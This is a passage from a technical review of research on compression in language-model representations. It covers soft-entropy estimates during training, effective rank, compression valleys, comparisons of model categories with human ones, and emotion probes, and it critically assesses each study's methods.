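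Each prompt included the model's ten previous answers, and without them the chains collapsed into degenerate vocabularies more often. Many chains first rose to the bound and then moved slowly down along it, losing distinctions while staying efficient, so a longer run might have ended with simpler vocabularies.

### Efficient words from detailed representations

These results concern the words that a speaker or model produces. In the colour model of Zaslavsky and colleagues, compression happens when the speaker maps a meaning to a word. The speaker starts with a different meaning for each of the 330 chips, and these meanings stay distinct even when chips share a word. For example, a person who uses one word for green and blue can still see the difference between them. A vocabulary can therefore be efficient even if the speaker's internal representations have a very high rate.

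The distinction also matters for later comparisons of language models' internal vectors with human categories. These comparisons apply a different measure of loss to a different kind of code, and some have led researchers to call human categories inefficient.

The chains provide some direct evidence that a model can use distinctions its vocabulary does not keep. The labels in the first generation were random, so similar colours could have different names. In one example prompt, two nearly identical mustard yellows are labelled "Feglu" and "Blim", and a model has to distinguish them to recall both labels correctly. With up to six words, all four models recalled roughly 80 per cent or more of the labels in their prompts, although their vocabularies later grouped similar colours.

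## Measuring compression during language-model training (2025 and 2026)

Researchers have also measured language models' activations, because a model's choice of colour words does not indicate how much information its internal representations keep. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) tested the two-phase claim of 2017, which came from networks with a few dozen neurons, on language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They report that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, adds information to the representations and then removes some of it, until the model approaches "optimal" compression. Several models did gain and then lose information in this way, but the claim that they end near the optimum has much weaker support, because the study compares them with a line that is not the IB bound.

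### The soft-entropy estimator

Sorting every activation into bins, as in 2017, takes too much memory in a model with 64 layers of 5,120 activations. Conklin and colleagues used a cheaper estimate called soft entropy, which Conklin had introduced in 2025. For each layer it works as follows:

1. Scale every activation vector to length 1, which leaves only its direction.
2. Choose 100 reference directions at random.
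3. Take the cosine of the angle between the vector and each reference direction, divide by a small number called the temperature, and convert the results into 100 probabilities that add up to 1. The nearest directions get the largest shares.
4. Average these probabilities over all the tokens in a sample of text and calculate the entropy of the average. This estimates H(Z).
5. Repeat step 4 for the tokens that share a label, such as every occurrence of "robin". The average over labels, weighted by how common each one is, estimates H(Z|X).

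I(X;Z) is estimated as the difference H(Z) − H(Z|X). Conklin and colleagues divide it by log 100, the highest entropy possible with 100 directions, and average over layers to get one number for the whole model. The temperature is roughly 1/√(2d ln 100) for a layer with d activations, or 0.0046 when d is 5,120. It has to be this small because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their cosines barely differ.

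A two-dimensional example shows how the estimate behaves. Suppose there are four reference directions, spaced 90 degrees apart, and the temperature is 0.5. The words "robin" and "sparrow" are equally common. "Robin" always has the same vector, which points along one of the reference directions, and "sparrow" always has another.

| Sparrow's vector compared with robin's | Estimated information about the word (bits) |
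|---|---|
| Opposite direction | 0.69 |
| At right angles | 0.47 |
| 10 degrees away | 0.005 |
| Same direction, twice as long | 0 |

In every row the true information is 1 bit, because the two words never share a vector. Like the 2017 bin counts, the estimate falls when the vectors move closer together, and it does not depend on their length. A drop in the estimate is therefore evidence of geometric compression, but it shows a loss of information only if the rest of the network cannot use the small differences that remain between the vectors.

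With 100 directions, the estimate also cannot exceed 6.6 bits per layer, while identifying one of 50,000 equally common tokens would take 15.6 bits. The highest value that any finished model reached for single tokens was 15% of that maximum, or about 1 bit. Conklin and colleagues use these figures to compare models on the same text and do not present them as a model's true entropy.

### Short windows in place of whole contexts

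Ideally, X would be all the text before a given point and Y all the text after it. But almost every long passage occurs only once, which leaves nothing to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore labelled each vector by a short window of one to four tokens. In "the robin sang from the roof", the vector at "sang" has the one-token label "sang" and the two-token label "robin sang". They labelled the following text with a window of the same width, so in the simplest version X is the current token and Y is the next one. Each vector still belongs to a single token, and the window only determines which vectors are grouped together.

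The sample was 10,000 passages of up to 512 tokens from C4, a broad crawl of the web. By comparing windows, they could also divide up the information:

I(Z; current and previous token) = I(Z; current token) + I(Z; previous token | current token).

Most of the information in the models was about the last four tokens. The smallest model studied in this way, with 1 billion parameters, kept more information about the current token and less about its context than the larger models did.

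### Expansion, then compression

The main results come from OLMo 2's public checkpoints. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. At first, its representations gained information about both the current token and the next. Later, information about the current token fell while information about the next stayed roughly level. This shift came as the prediction loss began to level off, as the 2017 theory would suggest. In an interview by Bhatia (2026), *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*, Conklin compared the model's path on the information plane to the numeral 7.

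The 32B model followed a similar path. With windows of three or four tokens, information about the preceding text and information about the following text fell together in the second phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happens because the text on either side of a point comes from nearly the same distribution, which makes it hard to drop one kind of information and keep the other. The two phases also appeared when they used 50 reference directions instead of 100, and when they used text from two other collections.

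The 1B model expanded in the same way but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound. SmolLM2, a 1.7B model from another family, also did not approach the bound. Conklin and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to compress so much data.

But two of EleutherAI's Pythia models showed the reverse. The 1.4B model compressed, while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues point out that Pythia models were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. That may be few enough for the smaller model to compress, but too few for the larger one to finish expanding. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. Training models of one size on different amounts of data would test it directly.

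### Is the compression optimal?

Conklin and colleagues draw the bound as the straight line I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y). They measure optimality by the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z), which equals 1 on the line. The line comes from the data-processing inequality: if Z depends on Y only through X, Z cannot carry more information about Y than about X. They acknowledge in a footnote that this line is generally looser than the true IB bound, so even the best possible code may fall below it.

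The gap can be large. In the earlier example with four words and four contexts, the code that separates robin, sparrow, trout and salmon uses 2 bits and keeps 1.029 bits of information about context. It lies on the true bound, but its optimality by this measure is only 0.51. If the vocabulary contained only robin and sparrow, with their 60–40 preferences, no code could score above 0.04. A model that reached the line would be optimal, since no code can do better, but for a model below the line, the ratio reflects both how good the code is and how predictable the text is. Models from different families also divide text into different tokens, so each family has its own true bound.

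Computing that bound would settle the question, but this is hard at this scale. Conklin and colleagues ran the iterative algorithm of Tishby, Pereira and Bialek on 300,000 sentences and found that it did not converge for vocabularies larger than about 50,000 tokens. Where it did converge, it ended at the expected point, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), and they assumed that the bound was a straight line up to that point. But every IB bound ends at that level, so the end point does not show whether the curve bends before reaching it.

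A more basic problem is that the data-processing inequality does not hold for the quantities they measured. Suppose half of all texts are "robin has feathers" and the other half are "trout has scales", and consider only the vectors at "has". The current token is always the same, so I(X;Z) is zero. But to predict the next word correctly, a model must encode the animal in its vector. I(Y;Z) is then 1 bit, although the inequality would require it to be zero.

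A two-token window would fix this example, but not a sentence in which the animal appears ten words earlier. The inequality is guaranteed only when X includes everything the vector can depend on, which here is up to 512 tokens. The appendix on the bound does not address shorter windows. Some of the four-token estimates violate the bound, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to noise from sparse data. Noise may be the reason, but a window this short could produce violations without it.

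Sparse data can also push the ratio towards 1. If a four-token sequence occurs only once in the sample, its group contains a single vector. When most sequences before and after the current point occur only once, the two information estimates become nearly equal, whatever the model has learned. This could partly explain why models look more optimal as the window widens. The effect should be smallest for single tokens, and Conklin and colleagues report that estimates for windows of up to three tokens begin to settle after about 5,000 passages.

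The results are therefore evidence that the measured information about tokens falls during later training, at least in the larger OLMo 2 models. They do not show how far any of these models is from the best possible code.

### Benchmark scores across 47 models

The ratio is related to performance, whatever it measures. Conklin and colleagues compared 47 finished models from six families by their average score on six benchmarks, which cover expert knowledge, mathematics, several kinds of reasoning, and following instructions. The table gives rank correlations for one-token windows. Preference information, in the last row, measures how much information the vectors carry about whether the model is processing an answer that raters preferred or one they rejected. Each prompt has one answer of each kind.

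| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token, I(Z;Y) | 0.08 |
| Ratio of the two ("optimality") | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The figure of 0.08 is too small to distinguish from chance, so better models do not clearly keep more information about the next token. They tend to keep less about the current token, and a larger share of their information is about the preceding tokens.

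These correlations do not show that compression makes a model better. Newer models usually have better data, longer training and more careful post-training (later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give good answers), any of which could change both the representations and the scores. Models from one family share much of their design, so the 47 models provide fewer than 47 independent tests. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations that control for the number of parameters, but not for the other differences. They suggest that developers could stop training when the ratio no longer improves, but leave testing this to future work. A causal test would have to change the compression while keeping the data and the rest of the training the same.

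The strongest correlation is with what the models keep, not how much they compress. Conklin and colleagues note that raters often preferred an answer because it was more correct or relevant. A model that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones will therefore have more preference information and also do better on tests. Of the six benchmarks, the instruction-following benchmark showed no relationship with the ratio (0.07) but did correlate with preference information (0.39).

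Post-training seems to strengthen the distinction a model draws between two answers to the same prompt, which can be very fine, without changing the overall rate much. Llama models consistently had more preference information after post-training, as did Gemma 3, but earlier Gemma models showed no clear pattern. A model can evidently learn a subtle distinction that its training rewards while keeping a low rate about tokens.

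### Fewer dominant directions

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how evenly the vectors spread over the available directions. They took the last layer's vector for the final token of each of 15,000 passages and calculated the effective rank,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th direction. If four directions have equal variance, the effective rank is 4. If one has 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, it is 2.6, although all four directions are still in use.

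Across OLMo 2 and Pythia models, the effective rank changed in three phases while the loss fell almost steadily:

- It dropped quickly at the very start, when the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context.
- It then grew two- to threefold. During this phase the Pythia models' predictions came to resemble the statistics of short phrases in the training data, and this resemblance peaked towards the end of the phase.
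- Finally it fell again as variance concentrated in the strongest directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in this phase.

The last two phases resemble the expansion and compression in *Learning is Forgetting*, but the two measures do not always agree. Li and colleagues report all three phases across the Pythia models, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, whereas the information estimates for Pythia 6.9B were still rising late in training. They describe their findings as primarily correlational.

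Li and colleagues did, however, reproduce the phases in a small model where they could vary the causes. The model had a linear layer followed by a classifier and was trained with cross-entropy. Compression appeared only when some classes were more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some words are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of activations in a layer. When they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, the effective rank rose and levelled off but did not later fall. Squared error is the loss in the exact theory of Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, so that theory does not explain the compression phase.

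In the small model, the common classes separated first, and the effective rank then grew as the predictions for those classes became more confident. The rare classes separated last, when the model had no spare dimensions. It therefore reused its existing directions, and the strongest of these grew fastest, so the effective rank fell while the model was learning new distinctions. If the same happens in language models, a "compression" phase could be when the model first represents an uncommon bird separately instead of merging it with other birds.

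Li and colleagues also tested how much the strongest directions in the trained models' representations matter. They removed directions, or kept only the strongest, and measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions.

| Directions used | Pythia 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.8% | 97.0% |
| All except the strongest 10 | 84.9% | 96.6% |
| All except the strongest 50 | 83.5% | 97.0% |
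| Only the strongest 50 | 31.8% | 30.8% |
| Only the strongest 10 | 22.5% | 15.5% |

Random guessing would answer 25 per cent of the questions correctly. The directions with the most variance were almost useless by themselves, and the models did just as well without them. The information needed to answer the questions was spread over directions that accounted for little of the variance. A measure based on variance can therefore change a lot without affecting the distinctions a model uses.

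Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank of an 8B Llama model through three stages of post-training. The effective rank rose while the model learned from example answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program verified as correct. After this last stage, the model solved more problems from a mathematics competition than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. They interpret this as a loss of variety in the model's answers.

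### Compression in the middle layers

Compression also varies between the layers of a single trained model. In many language models, the vectors in the middle layers seem to collapse onto very few directions and spread out again towards the end. Earlier work had proposed an information bottleneck explanation, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found a more mechanical cause. Its co-authors include Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, who had carried out the 2017 experiments with Tishby.

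In the middle layers, the vector for the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text, becomes a thousand or more times longer than it was in the first layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured compression by putting the vectors for all the tokens of one text into a matrix and calculating the entropy of its squared singular values. This entropy is low when a single direction accounts for nearly all the squared length in the matrix, and one enormous vector is enough to make that happen. They proved that the largest squared singular value is at least

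M + αR,

where M is the squared length of the first vector, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others line up with the first.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens. The first vector has length 1,000, and the other 99 have length 1 and are at right angles to it and to each other. The first direction then accounts for 99.99 per cent of the squared length. The entropy is 0.002 bits out of a possible 6.6, which looks like almost total compression, but a linear probe could still identify each of the other 99 tokens because each has its own direction.

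Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also intervened in the models, which gives stronger evidence about causes than correlations across models or checkpoints. In Llama 3 8B, they removed what one component of the first layer adds to the first token's vector. The vector's length then stayed close to that of the other tokens' vectors, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. The change also removed the attention sink, a pattern in which many parts of the model direct most of their attention to the first token even though it carries little meaning. In some other models, the sinks persisted after the compression was removed.

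This differs from the slow compression in *Learning is Forgetting*. In Pythia models it appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and then persisted. It would hardly affect the soft-entropy estimate, because scaling every vector to length 1 gives the first token no more weight than any other.

The middle layers are nevertheless the best for some purposes. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen vectors of each layer and got the highest accuracy between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model. On 32 embedding tasks, which use vectors to search, group or classify texts, the same layers beat the early and late layers by 10 to 20 per cent. Next-token prediction, by contrast, kept improving up to the last layers, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely rose until about halfway through the model.

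Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression helps embedding tasks because they depend on the general meaning of a text, while generation depends on the details that the last layers spread out again. The match in depth between compression and embedding performance is only a correlation. A stronger test would shorten the oversized vector and measure whether performance on the embedding tasks drops.

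Later layers cannot recover information that an entire earlier layer has lost. So if the last layers, where the representation expands, use the preceding text to choose between "robin" and "sparrow", the compressed layers must have preserved the difference in some form.

### Merged words or words in context

None of these measures uses semantic categories. The labels in *Learning is Forgetting* are tokens, short sequences and preferences, while effective rank and matrix entropy use no labels. The results are compatible with Conklin's view that compression brings functionally similar things close together, but they do not test it.

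One reason is that the estimated information about tokens can fall in two ways. The vectors for different words may draw together, as when robin and sparrow merge, or the vectors for a single word may spread apart because they depend more on its context. In the two-dimensional example, the estimate was 0.69 bits when robin and sparrow pointed in opposite directions. It falls to 0.47 bits if robin instead points along the first reference direction in half its contexts and the second in the other half, and sparrow is split the same way between the remaining two. The words still never share a vector, and the true information is still 1 bit. The second explanation is a serious possibility because better models have been found to hold a larger share of their information about preceding tokens.

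The information about the next token stays steady, which is some indirect evidence that the model merges words with similar meanings. Similar words tend to follow "robin" and "sparrow", so merging those two would lose little of that information, and less than merging "robin" with "sofa". But a model that shifted towards representing context without merging any words could produce the same path.

The soft-entropy estimator could separate these possibilities, because it accepts any label. If every word belongs to one category, then

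I(Z; word) = I(Z; category) + I(Z; word | category).

If a model erased fine distinctions, the second term would disappear and the first would remain. If its vectors merely became more dependent on context, both terms could shrink. Other researchers have instead compared clusters of word vectors with human categories, including across OLMo checkpoints.

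## Language models' categories compared with human ones (2025 and 2026)

Psychologists have recorded how people sort things into categories since the 1970s. Researchers can use these data to test whether a language model groups robin with sparrow and footstool with sofa, as people do. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest such test. It concludes that models form broad categories much like human ones but miss finer distinctions, and that models compress more aggressively than people. The models' groupings do agree with human ones more than chance would predict, but the compression claim rests on a comparison whose design almost guarantees a result in the models' favour.

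The human data came from three classic studies. Eleanor Rosch's two studies contributed 48 items in eight categories (1973) and 552 items in ten (1975). McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), who studied uncertain category membership, contributed 449 items in 18 categories. The combined benchmark has 1,049 items in what Shani and colleagues count as 34 categories. It includes people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category, such as orange being rated a more typical fruit than squash. The version of *From Tokens to Thoughts* presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 covers more than 40 models.

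### Agreement on broad categories

A model has a vector for each item but no list of categories, so Shani and colleagues grouped the vectors using a clustering algorithm called k-means. The algorithm starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. They set K to the number of human categories in each data set and averaged the results over 100 random starts.

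They compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is about 0 when two groupings agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they are identical. Averaged over the three data sets, every model did significantly better than random clustering. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, often matched or beat models with up to 72 billion. BERT is a 2018 model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas most of the others predict the next token.

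The agreement was far from complete, at least for a model's static vectors, which it looks up for each token before any layer has processed the text. For these, an appendix table gives AMI scores of only 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and 0.01 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B. (The same table lists negative values of normalised mutual information, which can never be negative, so its figures need checking.)

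Static vectors put models that split more words into pieces at a disadvantage. The items average 1.65 tokens each in BERT and 2.19 in Llama. If "robin" is split into "rob" and "in", the static vectors of those pieces reflect many unrelated words, and only later layers can combine them to represent the bird. Shani and colleagues argue that such differences cannot explain the results, because most models share much of their token vocabulary. But this argument is weakest for BERT, which did best, because it shares less than 16 per cent of its tokens with any other group of models.

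They also tracked OLMo-7B at 57 points in training. Agreement with the human categories rose quickly at first and then slowly, and it fluctuated considerably between checkpoints. The layer with the highest agreement shifted from layer 28 towards the middle of the network. Both gradient descent in a deep linear network and a growing supply of bits would usually produce broad categories early, so the quick rise does not favour either explanation. Because the benchmark contains only broad categories, the scores cannot show whether robin and sparrow later separated or merged.

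### Typicality and the vector for "bird"

To examine structure within categories, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item's vector and the vector for its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". They calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and people's typicality ratings. The table gives some of the results for static vectors.

| Source of the vectors | Rosch (1973) | Rosch (1975) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) |
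|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP, text part | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

The correlations for the large language models are weak, which Shani and colleagues take as evidence that the models capture little of the graded structure of human categories. They connect this weakness with compression. However, word2vec did much better with vectors of just 300 dimensions, while Llama's have thousands. CLIP, a small model that matches captions to pictures, also did better. Limited vector size therefore cannot explain the larger models' weak correlations with typicality.

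A more likely problem is that similarity to a category's name is a poor measure of typicality. Rosch and Mervis found that typical members share many attributes with other members, which suggests measuring typicality by comparing an item with the centre of its category. The vector for the name may be away from that centre, because people use the word "bird" in contexts where they would not use "robin".

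Suppose three vectors in a plane point at 0 degrees for robin, 10 for sparrow and 50 for penguin, and the vector for "bird" points at 40 degrees.

| Item | Similarity to "bird" | Similarity to the average of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Sparrow | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Penguin | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Penguin is the most typical bird when its vector is compared with that of the category name, but the least typical when it is compared with the average of the bird vectors. The vectors contain the information needed for the human ranking, but comparing them with the name does not extract it.

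It is not entirely clear which comparison the published correlations reflect, because the captions of the results tables describe similarity to a centre and the text describes similarity to a name. Either way, a single cosine is a narrow test. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's linear network represents typicality as a position along a particular direction, and a linear probe trained to predict the typicality ratings could be used to find such a direction. If that probe failed, it would be better evidence that a model had lost typicality.

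Deeper layers did not generally improve the correlations. At the layer where BERT-large's clusters best matched human categories, its correlations fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. T5, another older model, stayed between 0.22 and 0.28. A model can evidently match the broad categories well without ranking their members well.

### A score for compression and distortion

To compare compression in models and people, Shani and colleagues defined a score for any grouping C of the items X:

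L = I(X;C) + β · (distortion).

A lower score is better. The first term, which they call complexity, is the rate of a code that replaces each item with its group. If N items are equally likely and group c contains n_c of them, then

I(X;C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c.

For eight items in two groups of four, this is 3 − (4 × 2 + 4 × 2)/8 = 1 bit. For groups of six and two, it is 3 − (6 × 2.585 + 2 × 1)/8 = 0.81 bits. The uneven grouping has a lower rate because most items fall in the large group, where the code leaves six possibilities open. The rate depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on which items are in them.

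The distortion term is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. L is closer to ordinary rate-distortion theory than to the information bottleneck because it has no relevance variable and uses distances between vectors as a proxy for differences in meaning.

Shani and colleagues set β to 1 and calculated L for the human categories and for k-means clusters at a range of values of K. The clusters had a lower L than the human categories at most values of K in all three data sets, whether the clusters came from static vectors or from deeper layers. They also had lower average entropy, a separate measure of how varied the members of a group are. Shani and colleagues concluded that training drives models towards statistical compactness, while human categories give up some compactness to support flexible reasoning and communication.

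### Human categories in a model's vector space

Calculating the distortion requires a vector for every item, but the psychologists recorded only category membership and ratings. Shani and colleagues do not say in the text or the appendices which vectors they used to score the human categories. They give token embeddings as an example of X, so they probably used the models' own vectors for both groupings.

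In that case the comparison is unfair, because k-means searches for the grouping with the lowest total squared distance to the centres, which is what the distortion term measures. For a given K, no human grouping can have lower distortion in that space than the best k-means solution.

The complexity term cannot give the human categories an advantage over k-means clusters if the categories are about equal in size. Eight groups of six items have a complexity of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the highest possible with eight groups. If Rosch's 48 items divide evenly in this way, the best k-means solution with eight clusters must match or beat the human categories on both terms. This would be true even if the vectors were random.

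The eight words from the beginning can illustrate what the score rewards. They name four birds and four pieces of furniture, with two light and two heavy items of each kind. Suppose a model gives each word two coordinates, one for kind (−1 for birds and 1 for furniture) and one for weight (−1.2 for light items and 1.2 for heavy ones).

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and furniture | 1 | 1.44 | 2.44 |
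| Light and heavy | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

K-means splits the items into light and heavy, which makes the human categories look inefficient. Both groupings have the same rate, so the model has not compressed more than a person would. It places items slightly farther apart by weight than by kind. If the coordinates were ±1.2 for kind and ±1 for weight, the scores would be reversed.

K-means can also lower L by forming very uneven groups. One cluster of 41 items and seven clusters of a single item have a complexity of only 1.01 bits, compared with 3 bits for eight groups of six. That code gives almost no information about most of the items, but it may still score better than the human categories if the 41 vectors are reasonably close together.

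Scoring each grouping in its own space would not solve the problem, because L adds bits to squared distances. Doubling the length of every vector quadruples the distortion without changing the cosine of any angle, so β = 1 can set a different trade-off between bits and distortion for each model. The comparison would be fairer in a space that came from neither the model nor the human categories, such as one built from separate judgements of similarity. Shuffled human categories would also be a useful control, as shuffled names were in the study of Dutch and French words for containers. If the real categories scored better than shuffled ones in a model's space, they would group its vectors efficiently, even though k-means could improve on them.

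### Efficient colour names and inefficient categories

Studies of colour naming found human vocabularies close to the best possible trade-off, while Shani and colleagues found human categories inefficient. The findings are compatible because the studies measure different losses. In the colour studies, accuracy is how much information a word gives about the colour a speaker has in mind, based on a model of human vision. In Shani and colleagues' measure, L, a grouping loses accuracy when it joins items whose vectors are far apart in a language model.

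The two studies also treat the optimum differently. Zaslavsky and colleagues used the information bottleneck bound only as a standard for judging human vocabularies. K-means serves a similar purpose in the newer study, since it looks for the best grouping of a given set of vectors. But Shani and colleagues credit the success of k-means to the language model, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model uses those clusters.

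The colour studies weight each meaning by how often people are likely to need it, while L gives every item the same weight, so a band-aid counts as much as a dress in the category of clothing. Doubtful members like the band-aid are common in these data sets, partly because researchers wanted to study the edges of categories. These members may raise the distortion of human categories far more than they would in everyday conversation.

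Shani and colleagues suggest that human concepts seem inefficient because they have to support causal inference, action and communication. In information bottleneck terms, these are different relevance variables. A category such as furniture may lose a lot of information about which words occur together but very little about what belongs in a living room. This explanation is reasonable, but researchers could use it to justify almost any grouping if they chose the relevance variable after seeing the categories. Colour researchers had a model of vision that was independent of colour names, but nobody has an equally well-established space for furniture, crime and fruit.

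### No clear link with benchmark scores

Shani and colleagues compared 13 instruction-tuned models' values of L with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The correlation was −0.20 (p = 0.51). They concluded that compressing semantic categories does not translate directly into better performance.

A lower L means greater efficiency, so this negative correlation is consistent in direction with the positive correlation of 0.52 that Conklin and colleagues found between their ratio and benchmark scores across 47 models. With 13 models, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.39, so the experiment was too small to rule out a relationship of either sign.

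The measures also have little in common, since Conklin's ratio concerns tokens in running text and L evaluates clusters of isolated words. A model could keep little information about individual tokens in its later layers and still have word vectors that don't form compact clusters.

L may also depend more on the design of a model family than on the ability of its models. The four Gemma models all had L between 2.26 and 2.47, although their MMLU scores ranged from 37 to 72 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest L, at 1.32. Since distortion is never negative, the complexity of its clusters was at most 1.32 bits, less than the 1.58 bits that three equal groups would need. If that score came from eight or more clusters, most of the items must have been in one or two of them.

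Words in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian were more compressed than English ones, especially in small models. Shani and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training data in those languages. Tight clusters can therefore mean that a model has not yet learned the differences between words, so low L is not necessarily a sign of advanced learning.

### Twenty-eight emotions and two clusters

In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) examined finer distinctions and tested whether a linear probe could recover them. They used 36,308 English Reddit comments, each labeled with one of 27 emotions or "neutral". They also grouped these labels into seven families, such as fear and joy, and into four sentiment classes: positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral.

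The study covered seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. Iyer and colleagues gave each model a comment, asked it to name the comment's emotion, and recorded the vector at the last position of the prompt. They also recorded the models' answers, but these are ambiguous. For example, the smallest Llama model answered "Positive Emotional State" for a comment labelled "love". It might have missed the emotion, or recognised it and described it vaguely.

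Iyer and colleagues found that two clusters gave the highest silhouette score in every model. The score is high when vectors are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The two clusters largely separated positive comments from negative ones, with a balanced accuracy of 78 to 84 per cent. Neutral and ambiguous comments were less clearly divided between them.

Finer structure appeared as the number of k-means clusters increased. Agreement came within 5 per cent of its highest value at two to four clusters for the four sentiment classes, three to six for the seven families, and 13 to 17 for the 28 labels. The highest AMI with the 28 labels was only 0.17 to 0.21, so most clusters did not correspond closely to individual emotions.

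The overlaps between emotions were not random. Iyer and colleagues divided the comments into 28 clusters and calculated how often two comments fell into the same cluster.

| Relationship between the two comments | Probability of sharing a cluster |
|---|---|
| Same label | 0.140–0.176 |
| Different labels in the same family | 0.050–0.060 |
| Labels from different families | 0.027–0.031 |

Two comments about different emotions in the same family fell in the same cluster about twice as often as two comments from different families. In every model, the pair fear and nervousness ranked among the three most closely associated of the 378 label pairs, and grief and sadness ranked among the top eleven. This resembles the broad-to-fine structure that compression predicts, since the clusters mix emotions with similar meanings more often than unrelated ones.

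Some of the overlap probably comes from the labels. Annotators agreed relatively poorly about nervousness, so its boundary with fear is unclear to humans too. Only 85 comments are labelled "nervousness" and only 39 "grief", compared with 12,823 labelled "neutral". The results also depend on the clustering method. With a different method and distance measure, the advantage for emotions in the same family was positive in 35 to 93 per cent of the settings, depending on the model.

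### Erased or less prominent

The linear probes recovered much more than the clusters suggested. Iyer and colleagues trained them on 70 per cent of the comments, used 15 per cent to choose the settings, and tested them on the rest. They scored the probes by macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, balances false alarms against missed examples, and weights rare and common labels equally.

| Labels | Macro F1 of the probes |
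|---|---|
| 28 emotions | 0.360–0.404 |
| Seven families | 0.514–0.556 |
| Four sentiment classes | 0.623–0.654 |

A classifier that always answered "neutral" would score about 0.02 on the 28 labels, so the vectors contain substantial information about specific emotions. The probes are far from perfect, but unclear labels and a shortage of examples limit any classifier on this task.

Iyer and colleagues call the overall pattern "overcompression" relative to the 28 labels, which in the terms used here is geometric compression. The vectors vary most along a direction related to positive and negative feeling, and differences between specific emotions account for less of the variation. The clustering results don't show that the layer has a low rate.

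A layer can make a distinction less prominent without erasing it. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is −3 for negative comments and 3 for positive ones, and the second may distinguish fear from nervousness among the negative comments.

| Second activation | Result of k-means with two clusters | Error of a probe for fear against nervousness |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Positive against negative | 50% |
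| 0.5 for fear, −0.5 for nervousness | Positive against negative | 0% |
| The same, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 | Positive against negative | 16% |

If the positive comments vary along the second activation in the same way, the first activation accounts for 97 per cent of the variance in the noiseless layer, so k-means is likely to split along it. But the remaining 3 per cent is enough to identify the emotion. The distinction is lost completely only in the layer where the second activation is constant. Noise removes some of the information and leaves the rest usable.

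The published probes do not show which case applies to fear and nervousness. Each probe classified across all 28 labels, so a good overall score could come from easier distinctions, such as that between anger and gratitude. A probe trained only to distinguish fear from nervousness would answer the question directly, but it would need more data, because 15 per cent of the comments labelled "nervousness" is only about 13 examples.

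The smallest model's vectors contain far more information about emotion than its answers do. Llama 3.2 1B scored a macro F1 of only 0.055 when it named the emotion itself from the list of 28 labels, but a probe on its vectors scored 0.376, about as high as probes on models several times its size. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from about 25,000 labelled comments how the annotators used each word. Even so, it shows that a poor answer is weak evidence that a model has erased a distinction.

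An earlier comparison, also with Llama 3.2 1B, suggests that the task affects how prominent emotion becomes. When the model read a comment without any question, the highest AMI with the 28 labels was 0.106. When the prompt asked for the emotion, this rose to 0.171, and agreement with the four sentiment classes rose from 0.056 to 0.129. The position of the vector mattered even more, since averaging over all the words of the comment reduced the 28-label score from 0.171 to 0.045. A single measurement therefore cannot establish how much emotional detail a model's vectors contain, because the amount varies with the task and the position.

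Training can also make fine distinctions clearer. Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, compared posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 of them about mental health, with a table of symptoms that different conditions share. They trained two embedding models to identify the community each post came from. After training, the distances between communities matched the symptom table more closely, even though the labels did not indicate which communities had symptoms in common. The improvement was largest at the finest level of categories. In fully collapsed image classifiers, by contrast, training on labels pushes all classes equally far apart.

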